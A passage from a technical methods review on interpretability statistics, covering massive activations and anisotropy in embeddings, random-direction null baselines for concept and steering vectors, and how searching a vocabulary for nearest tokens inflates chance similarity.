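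Recent work has examined the mechanism behind massive activations. In the Llama and Qwen families, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them to one or two early blocks that write huge values into a few coordinates. The values persist through the middle layers until blocks near the end add almost equal values of the opposite sign. Models with a different arrangement of the normalization steps, which rescale each vector inside the network, predicted text just as well without massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answer failed to remove the activations, because the models rebuilt the same outlier inside that channel. The paper takes this as a sign that the activations have a function. If so, the function seems to depend on how the network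 normalizes its vectors, because a model with another normalization scheme can do without it.

Chance mostly determines which coordinates become large. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The three largest coordinates at the relevant token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. A list of coordinates to exclude from one network therefore can't be reused for another, even when the architecture and data are identical.

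The problem is also much worse in some models than in others. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in layers with values this large, one or two principal components explain 50–90% of the variance. Activations in Llama-3-8B reach only 30 to 40, in the final layers, and it takes hundreds of components to explain the variance.

### Nineteen encoders and nineteen metrics

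*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) is the most systematic test of how uneven geometry affects cosine. It covers nineteen encoders, models that turn a sentence into one vector, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Ten were trained so that cosine reflects similarity of meaning, and nine were plain language models. Parupudi scored sentence pairs from seven datasets with nineteen similarity measures that need no fitting, then computed each measure's Spearman (rank) correlation with human labels for whether the sentences matched in meaning.

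The study calls an encoder crowded if a single coordinate holds more than 1% of the total variance. On the ten well-spread encoders, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the nine crowded encoders, the margin was 0.055. A single rank-based measure accounted for 0.053 of that, so the margin does not come from picking the best of many measures. An encoder's training usually predicted its group, but there were exceptions. E5-Mistral is crowded even though it was trained for cosine, and the alternatives improved its results. Multilingual BERT is well spread even though it is a plain language model, and the alternatives did not improve its results.

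The share of variance in the largest coordinate also works as a one-number diagnostic. Across the nineteen encoders, it correlated with the gain over cosine at 0.95, or 0.86 by rank. Without GPT-2, an extreme case, the first figure falls to 0.91. The average cosine of random pairs, the traditional measure of anisotropy, correlated with the gain at 0.69, and the participation ratio at about 0.55. Parupudi notes that the gap between the measures is smaller by rank and doesn't present the largest coordinate's share as the only correct measure.

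These numbers have different uses for a null model, as the table shows for five of the encoders. The participation ratio (PR) is the reported fraction multiplied by the encoder's width, and the last column is 1/√PR.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance in largest coordinate | Participation ratio | Chance standard deviation after centering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
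| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 2 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.466 | 3.2% | 16 | 0.25 |
| BERT-base | 768 | 0.549 | 1.5% | 50 | 0.14 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 0.696 | 0.2% | 122 | 0.09 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 0.018 | 0.4% | 142 | 0.08 |

E5-large looks more anisotropic than Mistral-7B by the traditional measure, average cosine, yet no alternative similarity measure beats cosine on E5-large by a useful margin. Its vectors share a large mean, which raises every score by a similar amount, and no single coordinate dominates the differences. Mistral-7B has a lower average cosine and a much wider spread. A cosine of 0.08 between two of its centered sentence vectors would be only about a third of a standard deviation, even though the vectors have 4,096 coordinates. GPT-2's average of 0.996 is higher than the 0.885 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured in its last layer, probably partly because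 Parupudi's sentence vectors are averages over tokens, and averaging reduces the variance but not the shared mean. A chance baseline for tokens therefore does not apply to sentences, even within one model.

Parupudi removed the top ten principal directions from every encoder to test whether they cause cosine's disadvantage. On the crowded encoders, cosine's correlation with the human labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the effect depends on which directions are removed. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because those directions carry meaning.

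Parupudi does not call this causal proof, because removing the top directions also removes anything else they encode. Cosine also performs poorly on nearly all the crowded encoders but only one well-spread encoder, so crowding and poor performance are hard to separate completely. Crowding still predicted the gain (0.93) when Parupudi held cosine's quality fixed. The texts were short and mostly English. The vectors represented whole sentences, and concept vectors may have a different geometry.

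### Clusters and word frequency

A single mean and covariance can also misdescribe the space when embeddings are clustered. A 2021 study by Cai and colleagues, cited by Parupudi and by Timkey and van Schijndel, found that embeddings form separate clusters that are more isotropic inside than the space as a whole. The distances between clusters add variance along a few directions, so the whole space looks anisotropic even if each cluster is isotropic.

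After global centering, two unrelated members of one cluster still share their cluster's offset from the overall mean. The formula for the expected cosine still applies, with this offset in place of μ and the variance within the cluster in place of T. If the squared offset is a third of that variance, unrelated members have an expected cosine of 0.25. A researcher who compares the similarity of two emotion vectors with that of random pairs from the entire vocabulary may therefore find only that both emotion words are abstract nouns. Random pairs from the same cluster make a stricter baseline.

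The baseline should also match the compared words in frequency. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences in which the same word appears with either the same or a different meaning. BERT's cosines were lower for more common words in both groups, even after controls for the number of senses. Among the most frequent words, people judged 54% of the pairs to share a meaning, while a cut-off on cosine classified only 25% that way. In a second dataset, adding frequency to a linear prediction of human ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%, so a simple correction for frequency doesn't solve the problem. Because rare words get higher cosines than common ones for the same degree of similarity, a baseline of common words would make two rare concepts look too much alike.

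### Repairs to cosine

Instead of adjusting the baseline, a researcher can change the vectors or the score.

| Repair | Keeps | Discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centering | Differences between vectors and all variances | The shared mean |
| Removing top components, after centering | All other directions at their original scale | Everything along the removed directions |
| Standardizing each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Every coordinate and the correlations between coordinates | The mean and scale of each coordinate |
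| Rank correlation | The order of the coordinates within each vector | The sizes of the values |

Timkey and van Schijndel compared all four by how well the similarities matched human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Centering helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very high variance as well as a large mean. Removing the top seven components generally helped, but it barely improved the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, removing only one component worked better than removing seven, so the number removed can change the conclusion. Standardizing helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Rank correlation improved every layer of every model, though often by less.

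Standardizing works well because rogue dimensions lie along single coordinates. It does not remove a dominant direction that combines many coordinates. If every pair of 768 standardized coordinates had a correlation of 0.1, the participation ratio would still be only about 89. Whitening also removes those correlations, but it magnifies the directions with the least variance, which may be mostly noise. Standardizing has this problem to a lesser degree, since it gives a coordinate that hardly varies as much weight as any other.

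Rank correlation limits the influence of a rogue dimension. A coordinate that is the largest in both vectors contributes at most 3(d − 1)/(d(d + 1)) to the score, or about 0.4% when d is 768, whereas it can contribute 99% of a cosine. Rank correlation also doesn't require a sample of other vectors to estimate means and variances. But unrelated vectors can still have similar rankings if the ordinary coordinates have different means, so the chance score is not necessarily zero.

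Standardizing and ranking depend on the coordinate system, whereas centering and removing components do not. A researcher who standardizes and uses random rotations as a null model should therefore rotate after standardizing. Rotating first would spread each rogue dimension over many coordinates, where standardizing cannot remove it, and the null scores would then come from a more anisotropic space than the real scores.

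Whether a repair discards noise or signal depends on the claim. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, argue against treating anisotropy purely as a defect. They found that training updates concentrate more along the leading directions of the activations than along an equal number of control directions, which suggests that part of the unevenness results from what the model is learning. Researchers can reasonably remove a coordinate that tracks full stops if their claim is about which words a model treats as similar in meaning, but not if it is about everything the model represents, in which case they should report the score both with and without the repair. In either case, they should apply the same repair to every null score.

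## Choosing a random-direction baseline for concept and steering vectors

To test a claim about a concept vector, a researcher replaces it with other vectors and repeats the analysis. The resulting null scores form the random-direction baseline. Researchers can draw the replacements in several ways, and a concept vector that easily beats one kind may fail to beat another.

### How researchers make the vectors

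Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector from two prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They ran a model on each prompt, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, and multiplied the difference by a chosen strength. Adding the result to the activations for "I hate you because" changed the continuation from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector about weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's outputs that contained wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

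A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the concept, so researchers now usually average over many pairs. In contrastive activation addition (CAA), each pair typically consists of one question with two opposite answers, such as one that flatters the user and one that doesn't. If h(x) is the activation for text x at the chosen layer, the vector v is the average of the n differences:

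dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻), v = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n

When researchers claim that a concept or steering vector resembles another vector, the test statistic is the cosine similarity between the two. When they claim that adding the vector changes the model's behaviour in a specific way, the statistic is the change in a behaviour score.

### Ways to draw a null vector

Most null vectors come from a distribution with mean zero and some covariance M, which determines their typical cosine with a fixed vector u of length 1. The dot product of u with a null vector has variance uᵀMu, and the null vector's squared length averages tr M, the sum of M's diagonal entries. Hence

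standard deviation of the cosine ≈ √(uᵀMu / tr M)

For a claim that two vectors are similar, u is the vector the researcher keeps fixed while replacing the other with null vectors. For a steering claim, u is the steering vector, and the formula gives its typical overlap with the null vectors that replace it.

In the table, the entries of z and a are independent standard normal samples. The columns of U are the top k principal components of the activations, and s is the length of u's projection onto their span. C is the covariance of the activations, and each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

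| Null vectors | How to draw one, before rescaling | Standard deviation of the cosine with u |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic | z | 1/√d |
| Top components | Ua | s/√k |
| Covariance-matched | C^(1/2) z | √(uᵀCu / tr C) |
| Sign-randomized | (ε₁d₁ + … + εₙdₙ)/n | √(mean of (dᵢ·u)² / mean of \|dᵢ\|²) |
| Same recipe, other prompts | Mean difference over unrelated pairs | No formula; measure it |

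Random isotropic vectors match the vector being tested only in number of dimensions and, after rescaling, in length. Comparing against them shows whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the behaviour, for example by making the model incoherent, but it cannot show that the named concept is responsible. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from this control that the effect of a steering vector for analogies is "intrinsic to the computed direction, not a generic perturbation artifact".

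Isotropic vectors are also an easy baseline to beat when activation variance is concentrated in relatively few directions, because they mostly point where activations hardly vary. The activation variance along an isotropic unit vector averages tr C/d, where C is the activation covariance matrix and d is the dimension. Along a covariance-matched unit vector, it is about tr C divided by the participation ratio. With 4,096 dimensions and a participation ratio of 100, the variance along the covariance-matched vector is about 41 times as large.

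Drawing null vectors from the span of the top k principal components confines them to the directions in which activations vary most. This helps identify effects that any high-variance direction would produce. But the choice of k is arbitrary, and the draw weights all k components equally. If k is 8 and a vector u lies entirely within the span, chance cosines with u have a standard deviation of 0.35, so a cosine of 0.5 would be unremarkable. If u lies mostly outside the span, its cosines with the null vectors must be small, and the baseline is again easy to beat.

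Covariance-matched directions don't require choosing k, because they give every axis its actual share of the variance. They should have mean zero, because subtracting one activation from another cancels the shared mean. They account for similarity that comes from anisotropy, but not from the prompts. The two texts in a CAA pair share most of their words, so the differences between their activations may vary along quite different axes from the activations themselves.

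Sign randomization independently swaps the two labels in each pair with probability 1/2, which reverses dᵢ when they are swapped. The prompts, activations and averaging stay the same, and only the consistent orientation of the pairs is lost. The baseline therefore accounts for effects that the prompts' subject matter or the fitting procedure would produce under any labels. For unpaired prompts, label shuffling serves the same purpose by randomly reassigning the labels across all prompts.

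In *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), Llama-3.2-3B answered questions that came with a misleading hint and then explained its answers. Erasing a direction that identifies the hint had a small effect on the explanation, though a larger one than erasing a covariance-matched direction. However, erasing a direction fitted to shuffled hint labels reproduced 61–76% of the hint direction's effect.

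If the two sides of every pair also differ in something other than the concept, sign randomization does not control for that difference. Vectors built the same way from other prompts can, because they include whatever the construction method contributes. Suppose a researcher makes two concept vectors by subtracting the same neutral average m₀ from the concept averages m₁ and m₂. If the three averages are unrelated and equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two vectors are the sides that meet at m₀. Their cosine is therefore 0.5, even though the concepts are unrelated. Isotropic, covariance-matched and sign-randomized vectors all have an average cosine of zero with m₂ − m₀, so 0.5 would look high compared with any of these baselines. If the baseline vectors were instead built from unrelated concepts and the same neutral prompts, their average cosine with m₂ − m₀ would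 also be about 0.5.

When the baseline uses vectors built from other prompts, the choice of those prompts matters too. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) made vectors for Kantian ethics and utilitarianism by contrasting instructions to apply each theory with a neutral instruction. Only 5–8% of each vector's squared length lay along the axis that separates the two, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.84–0.90. Adding either vector moved the models' scores for both theories alike, apparently because both vectors mostly encode a request to apply some ethical framework. Comparison with a competing theory's vector revealed this problem, which vectors about cooking or sport would not have done. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, had distinct effects, so the control does not make every vector fail.

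### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

An experiment on GPT-2 small shows that an isotropic baseline can mislead. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) moved layer-6 activations various distances along a chosen direction and measured how much the next-token predictions changed, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over about two million tokens. Such experiments rest on the idea that a network should react more strongly to the directions it computes with. Previous studies had mostly compared those directions with isotropic ones. Lee and Heimersheim found that covariance-matched directions changed the predictions more than isotropic ones did, so beating an isotropic direction may show only that a direction lies where activations vary.

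Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, had already matched the covariance, but in a way that introduced another problem. They drew a random activation r and moved the original activation x towards it. After a fraction t of the distance, the activation is

x + t(r − x) = (1 − t)x + tr

The step therefore removes part of the original activation as well as adding something new. Two real activations in layer 6 are about 82 units apart on average, so a step of 41 units towards a typical one removes half of x. Adding an SAE feature's direction removes nothing, so the comparison is unfair.

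Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random activations, neither of which is x. If both have covariance C, their difference has mean zero and covariance 2C, so rescaling it gives the covariance-matched direction in the table. Moving along this direction changed the predictions less than moving the same distance along a direction that contained −x.

The correction undermined Heimersheim and Mendel's earlier finding that GPT-2 reacts more to a step towards another real activation than to a step towards a random one. This gap would be expected if differences between real activations consist of features, but it almost vanished once neither kind of direction contained −x. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in the result.

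The covariance-matched baseline can also make SAE reconstruction errors look less abnormal. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the predictions much more than an isotropic step of the same length, and researchers had described these errors as pathological. In layer 6, a covariance-matched step has nearly the same effect as the reconstruction, although the match varies considerably between layers. Even this baseline isn't perfectly fair, because a reconstruction error removes whatever part of x the SAE failed to reproduce.

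All SAE feature directions had more effect than isotropic directions. Some had more effect than covariance-matched directions and others had less, depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity. SAEs that use fewer features per token had more influential directions. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions did not have more influential features than ordinary SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that at least some of these features are more isotropic.

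### Three baselines for one steering vector

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared three kinds of null vector on the same task. They made a CAA vector from 128 pairs to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, and added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The behaviour score was the model's relative preference between two fixed answers, and the vector raised it by 4.23. For the null vectors, they drew 320 isotropic directions, 320 within the top eight principal components and 320 with randomized signs.

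The team preregistered its criteria. It named sign randomization the strongest of the three baselines because that method keeps the pairs, their geometry and the averaging. The vector had to beat all three baselines at a threshold of 0.01, after correction for multiple tests, on both the mean effect and the seventh-smallest of the 128 effects on individual test items. The second statistic was included to detect harm to some items even when the average was good.

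| Null vectors | Draws that matched or beat the mean effect | Corrected p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the CAA vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Top eight components | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The mean effect beat the first two baselines but narrowly failed against sign randomization. It would have passed with two successful draws instead of four, or at the usual threshold of 0.05. The seventh-smallest effect, −1.5, failed against all three baselines, so the vector failed the test overall. Luo and colleagues did not measure how often this second statistic detects a real effect, so its failure is weak evidence against the vector.

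After the test, the team reconstructed all 960 directions from the saved random seed and computed their cosines with the CAA vector. The isotropic figure matches 1/√d for the model's 5,120 dimensions. The figure for the top components implies that these eight directions contain about 90% of the CAA vector's squared length. A quarter of the sign-randomized vectors had cosines of at least 0.5. The four that beat the CAA vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they closely resembled the vector they were supposed to replace.

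The reason is that the formula for sign-randomized vectors depends on how much of a typical difference lies along the average difference, a quantity Luo and colleagues call A. For their vector, A is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more prompts does not automatically reduce the overlap. They also simulated sign-randomized vectors for three sets of prompt pairs at seven layers each, in two related models. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

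The effect of a null vector rose steeply with its cosine similarity to the CAA vector. Directions with a cosine near 0 produced about 29% of the CAA vector's effect on average, those near 0.3 produced 73%, and those near 0.9 produced 97%. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so the average effect near 0 would be zero if the score responded linearly. The positive average suggests that part of the score change comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Direction still matters, because reversing the CAA vector changed the score by −3.90. These percentages pool three kinds of null vector and cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, so they do not isolate the effect of cosine similarity.

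### Near-copies among the null vectors

The sign-randomized test can still be valid when its null vectors overlap with the observed vector. Under the null hypothesis, the labels within each pair are interchangeable, so the observed vector is another draw from the null distribution, regardless of its cosine similarity to the other draws.

The overlap makes the result hard to interpret, because a failure may mean only that near-copies of a good vector work nearly as well. Suppose all 128 differences were identical. After rescaling, about half of the sign-randomized vectors would equal the steering vector and the rest would be its exact opposite. The p-value would be about 0.5, however specific the vector's effect. Braun (2025) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that CAA vectors steer more reliably when their training differences point in similar directions.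 The test may therefore have the least power for some of the vectors that work best.

Discarding null vectors with high cosines would not solve the problem, because the observed vector has a cosine of 1 with itself. The same rule would exclude it, so the remaining draws would no longer be a fair comparison. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the distribution of cosines alongside the p-value. Both can be computed from the stored activations without running the model again.

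Another option is to balance the signs so that exactly half are positive. The component shared by all the differences then cancels, leaving only their variation around the average. But a balanced draw cannot produce the observed vector, which uses all positive signs, so the argument for an exact p-value no longer applies.

In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues balanced the signs, with eight of each in every block of 16 pairs. Vectors that make a model continue English text in French passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so it is possible for a vector to pass. A vector against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of these three positive results held in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a slight departure from interchangeable labels.

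Passing would not prove that the sycophancy vector represents sycophancy either. In its training pairs, the preferred answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so a vector for "No" would also be consistent across pairs. A separate experiment by Luo and colleagues suggests that this kind of problem is real. They posed 64 facts to Qwen and DeepSeek, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right, and scored the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score for correcting the mistaken user. In three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, which looks more like general disagreement than a preference for the truth.

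### Matching length and drawing enough vectors

A longer steering vector usually has a larger effect, so null vectors for a steering claim need the same length as the observed vector. This matters most for sign-randomized vectors, because the reversed differences partly cancel the others in the average. With 128 pairs, sign-randomized vectors are typically about 9% as long as a single difference. The observed vector can be much longer, so without rescaling it could have a larger effect just because of its length.

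Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength c of each vector v until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated, neutral prompts by the same KL divergence, between 0.09 and 0.11. For small changes,

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the predictions are to movement in each direction. The neutral prompts have to be separate from the behaviour test, or the adjustment could favour whichever strength gives the best score.

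The result depends on the type of null vector and on what it is matched to. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested CAA vectors in four models against the 97.5th percentile of each baseline. Depending on the model, the CAA vectors exceeded this threshold in 91–100% of settings when the baseline was isotropic vectors of equal length, 80–91% when it was random vectors with equal KL divergence, and 53–96% when it was label-shuffled vectors.

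Giving all directions the same length isn't enough when a researcher erases or swaps the component of an activation along a direction, because the size of the edit also depends on the activation. In one of Eftekharizadeh's experiments, on Llama-3.2-1B, swaps along the direction under study were about three times as large as those along shuffled-label directions and twelve times as large as those along covariance-matched ones, although every direction had length 1. The researcher should measure and report the size of the edits.

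Testing against several baselines raises the number of null vectors needed for each. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws per baseline, but correcting for three baselines made the smallest possible p-value 3/101, or about 0.03, which is above their threshold of 0.01. Reaching that threshold takes at least 300 draws per baseline. Raj used 20 per baseline and so treats the percentiles as descriptive. With the usual interpolation, the 97.5th percentile of 20 scores lies between the two highest, so an unrelated vector would exceed it between 4.8% and 9.5% of the time instead of 2.5%.

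Testing a similarity claim against thousands of random vectors takes almost no compute, because each vector requires only a dot product. Testing a steering claim takes far more, because the researcher must run the model on every test prompt for each vector. A researcher with a fixed amount of compute must therefore choose between more random vectors, which allow a smaller p-value, and more test prompts, which measure each vector's effect more precisely.

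## Searching a large vocabulary for the best match

The null vectors in the previous section are appropriate when a researcher chose both vectors in advance. Often the researcher chooses only one, compares it with every token in the vocabulary and names it after the closest ones. In vocabulary projection, the usual form of this search, the researcher takes the dot product of a direction with every token's unembedding and reads the tokens with the highest scores. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the example of an SAE feature that researchers label a food feature because its top tokens include "Food" and "food". But every direction has a nearest token, and the best score found by chance rises with the number of candidates, an effect called search inflation.

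### The best of N chance cosines

Take one random direction in d dimensions and N token vectors, all independent and isotropic. Each cosine then has the density given earlier, which Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, also use. Integrating its upper tail gives the probability that a single token has a cosine of at least t, for t well above 1/√d:

P(t) ≈ (1 − t²)^((d − 1)/2) / (t√(2πd))

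All N tokens stay below t with probability (1 − P(t))^N, which is about exp(−N·P(t)). As t increases, this probability climbs quickly from almost 0 to almost 1 around the point where N·P(t) = 1, so the best cosine usually lies near that point. The power of (1 − t²) changes much faster than anything else in P(t). Keeping only that power, and writing d for d − 1, gives N(1 − t²)^(d/2) = 1, and therefore

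best cosine ≈ √(1 − N^(−2/d)) ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

The second form holds when ln N is much smaller than d, because N^(−2/d) = exp(−2 ln N / d) is then close to 1 − 2 ln N / d.

The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens. The natural logarithm of 50,257 is 10.8, so the two forms give 0.167 and 0.168. Both are a little high as typical values because they leave out the denominator t√(2πd), which is about 12 here. With it restored, the expected number of tokens beyond 0.167 is about 1/12, and only about 8% of random directions have one. A better approximation to the median is

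median best cosine ≈ √((2 ln N − ln ln N − 1.8) / d)

which gives 0.151. A token chosen in advance would have a cosine that high with only about one random direction in 72,500.

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens | Median best cosine | 95th percentile | √(1 − N^(−2/d)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 50,257 | 0.151 | 0.170 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2-large | 1,280 | 50,257 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
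| Gemma-2B | 2,048 | 256,000 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.110 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.076 |

Vocabulary size has little effect on the best chance match, because the match depends on the logarithm of that size. Doubling GPT-2's vocabulary would raise the median only from 0.151 to 0.156. For the same reason, a search over isotropic vectors cannot explain a very large cosine. In 768 dimensions, a chance match of 0.5 would take about 10⁴⁸ candidates. *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (Demski, Ustun and colleagues, 2014) relies on this property to build word vectors out of random ones, since the number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

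Inflation is worse when neither vector is fixed. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, derived the limiting distribution of the largest correlation among all pairs of N random vectors. There are about N²/2 pairs, so the exponent −2/d becomes −4/d. With GPT-2's values of N and d, the closest pair of random vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.22.

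### Dependence and unevenness in real vocabularies

Real tokens are not independent. The tokens "dog", "Dog", "dogs" and "dog" with a leading space usually have similar vectors, so they do not count as four separate chances of a high cosine. This lowers the best cosine expected by chance, but not by much. If GPT-2's tokens came in groups of five near-copies, N would fall to about 10,000 and the median best cosine to 0.137. For an isotropic target, 0.170 remains an upper limit on the 95th percentile however the tokens are arranged, because the probability that at least one token exceeds a value is at most the sum of the separate probabilities.

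That limit fails when the target also comes from an uneven distribution, as concept vectors generally do. If the participation ratio were 100, target and tokens would both behave roughly like isotropic vectors in 100 dimensions, and the median best cosine among 50,257 tokens would be 0.40 instead of 0.15. A shared mean can raise it further. The formula is therefore a reasonable first check on a raw cosine, but a p-value requires running the search on null targets with realistic covariance.

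*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trains vectors that act as extra words in the prompts of Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B. Some make the model answer in a particular language, such as French, and another, called "and", combines two instructions. The nearest ordinary token to each language vector was the name of the language, with a cosine of 0.44–0.52. The nearest neighbours of the "and" vector had cosines of 0.09–0.10, which the paper describes as "effectively near-random". But both models have 4,096 dimensions, so the isotropic median is about 0.07, and fewer than one random direction in a thousand would have a neighbour at 0.09. The value may still be ordinary for these embedding spaces if they are uneven enough.

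The language vectors' cosines are far higher than a search over a large vocabulary would produce by chance, but they could instead come from initialization. Each vector started training as the average embedding of the words in its written instruction, and the paper acknowledges that such vectors can be expected to stay near related words. The cosine before training is the appropriate baseline for a claim that training moved a vector towards "French".

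### Descriptions made of several words

A researcher who describes a direction with several words has far more candidates to choose from than one who uses a single word. Suppose someone takes the ten tokens nearest a random direction in GPT-2 small, scales each to length 1 and adds them up. Their cosines with the direction range from about 0.13 to 0.15 and average 0.136, so the dot product of the sum with the direction is about 1.36.

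The search selected all ten tokens for pointing slightly towards the target, so they share a component in that direction. Their sum has length 1.36 along the target and about √9.8 perpendicular to it, which gives a total length of √(1.36² + 9.8), or about 3.41. Its cosine with the target is therefore 1.36/3.41, or 0.40. If the tokens were perpendicular to one another, the sum would have length √10, or 3.16, and the cosine would be 0.43. For a direction chosen in advance, 0.40 would be about 11 standard deviations above zero.

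A more thorough search could find a higher cosine by picking tokens whose components perpendicular to the target direction cancel. There are about 3 × 10⁴⁰ sets of ten tokens, and setting N to that number in the first formula gives 0.46. The probability that at least one set exceeds this value is below 4%, however much the sets overlap. The best ten-token description of a random direction thus has a cosine between about 0.40 and 0.46, so ten well-chosen tokens can account for a sixth to a fifth of a random vector's squared length.

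The same problem arises in regression. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, took gene-activity measurements from 90 people and predicted one gene from 47,292 others. A standard selection method picked 25 predictors, and the fitted values correlated with the real ones at 0.92. By the arithmetic above, the 25 best of 47,292 independent noise variables would also give a correlation of about 0.9 in a sample this small. Fan and colleagues therefore propose comparing the observed fit with the distribution of the best fit that any 25 predictors achieve when the predictors are unrelated to the outcome. They estimate this distribution by simulation, because it depends on how the predictors correlate with one another.

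### Themes in lists of nearest words

Search inflation raises the score. Interpretive inflation is a separate problem that arises when a person or a language model reads the resulting list and finds a theme in it, which can happen even when the score is ordinary.

The ten tokens nearest to a random vector in GPT-2-large's embedding space are usually unrelated, but perhaps one list in five has a common thread by chance, such as several third-person singular present-tense verbs. That rate is one person's impression from a small number of lists, with no blind rating and no fixed definition of a theme, so the real figure could easily be half or twice as high.

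The geometry predicts a rate well above zero. In GPT-2 small, for example, an unrelated token has a 0.02% chance of being among the ten nearest to a random vector. The chance rises to about 5% for a token whose cosine with the top-ranked token is 0.5, and to about 39% at a cosine of 0.8. When a verb ranks first by chance, the tokens most similar to it therefore tend to rank high too. Their shared theme is a real property of the vocabulary even though the direction has no special connection with it.

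Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) measured this problem for sentences in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They embedded about 625,000 sentences from four collections of text and chose directions in BERT's final layer, some of them single neurons (individual coordinates) and others random. Two annotators looked at either the ten sentences furthest along each direction or ten sentences drawn at random, without knowing which kind of set they had.

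| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions did as well as neurons. When both annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. At least one annotator also found a pattern in more than half of the sets of random sentences, so a single reader who wants to find a theme has a good chance of finding one even in sentences chosen at random.

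The patterns also changed between text collections. In a collection of online questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, but in Wikipedia passages they were historical statements that began with a date. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to clustering. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of any direction tends to hold sentences of one kind, and each collection occupies its own region of the space.

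These rates limit how strongly a coherent theme supports the claim that a vector represents a real concept. If one random list in five is coherent, a theme multiplies the odds of a real concept by at most 5, even if every genuine concept vector produces a coherent list. If 82% of random lists are coherent, it multiplies the odds by at most about 1.2. The base rate also depends on who judges the lists, and the judge is increasingly a language model. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) includes a baseline prompt that shows a model a neuron's top tokens and example texts, requests a description of up to 50 words and asks, "Is there a coherent theme?" Running the same prompt on lists from random directions would show how often the model answers yes for those lists too.

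### Continuous prompts that decode to arbitrary text

Nearest words can also mislead when the match is far too close to be a coincidence. An early demonstration involved continuous prompts, which are sequences of vectors that researchers train and place before a model's input to make it perform a task. These vectors need not equal any token's embedding, so people tried to interpret them by replacing each one with its nearest token.

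Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out to find prompts that work well but decode to whatever text they liked. They trained each prompt p to minimize

task loss(p) + γ × (mean squared distance between p and the embeddings of the chosen text)

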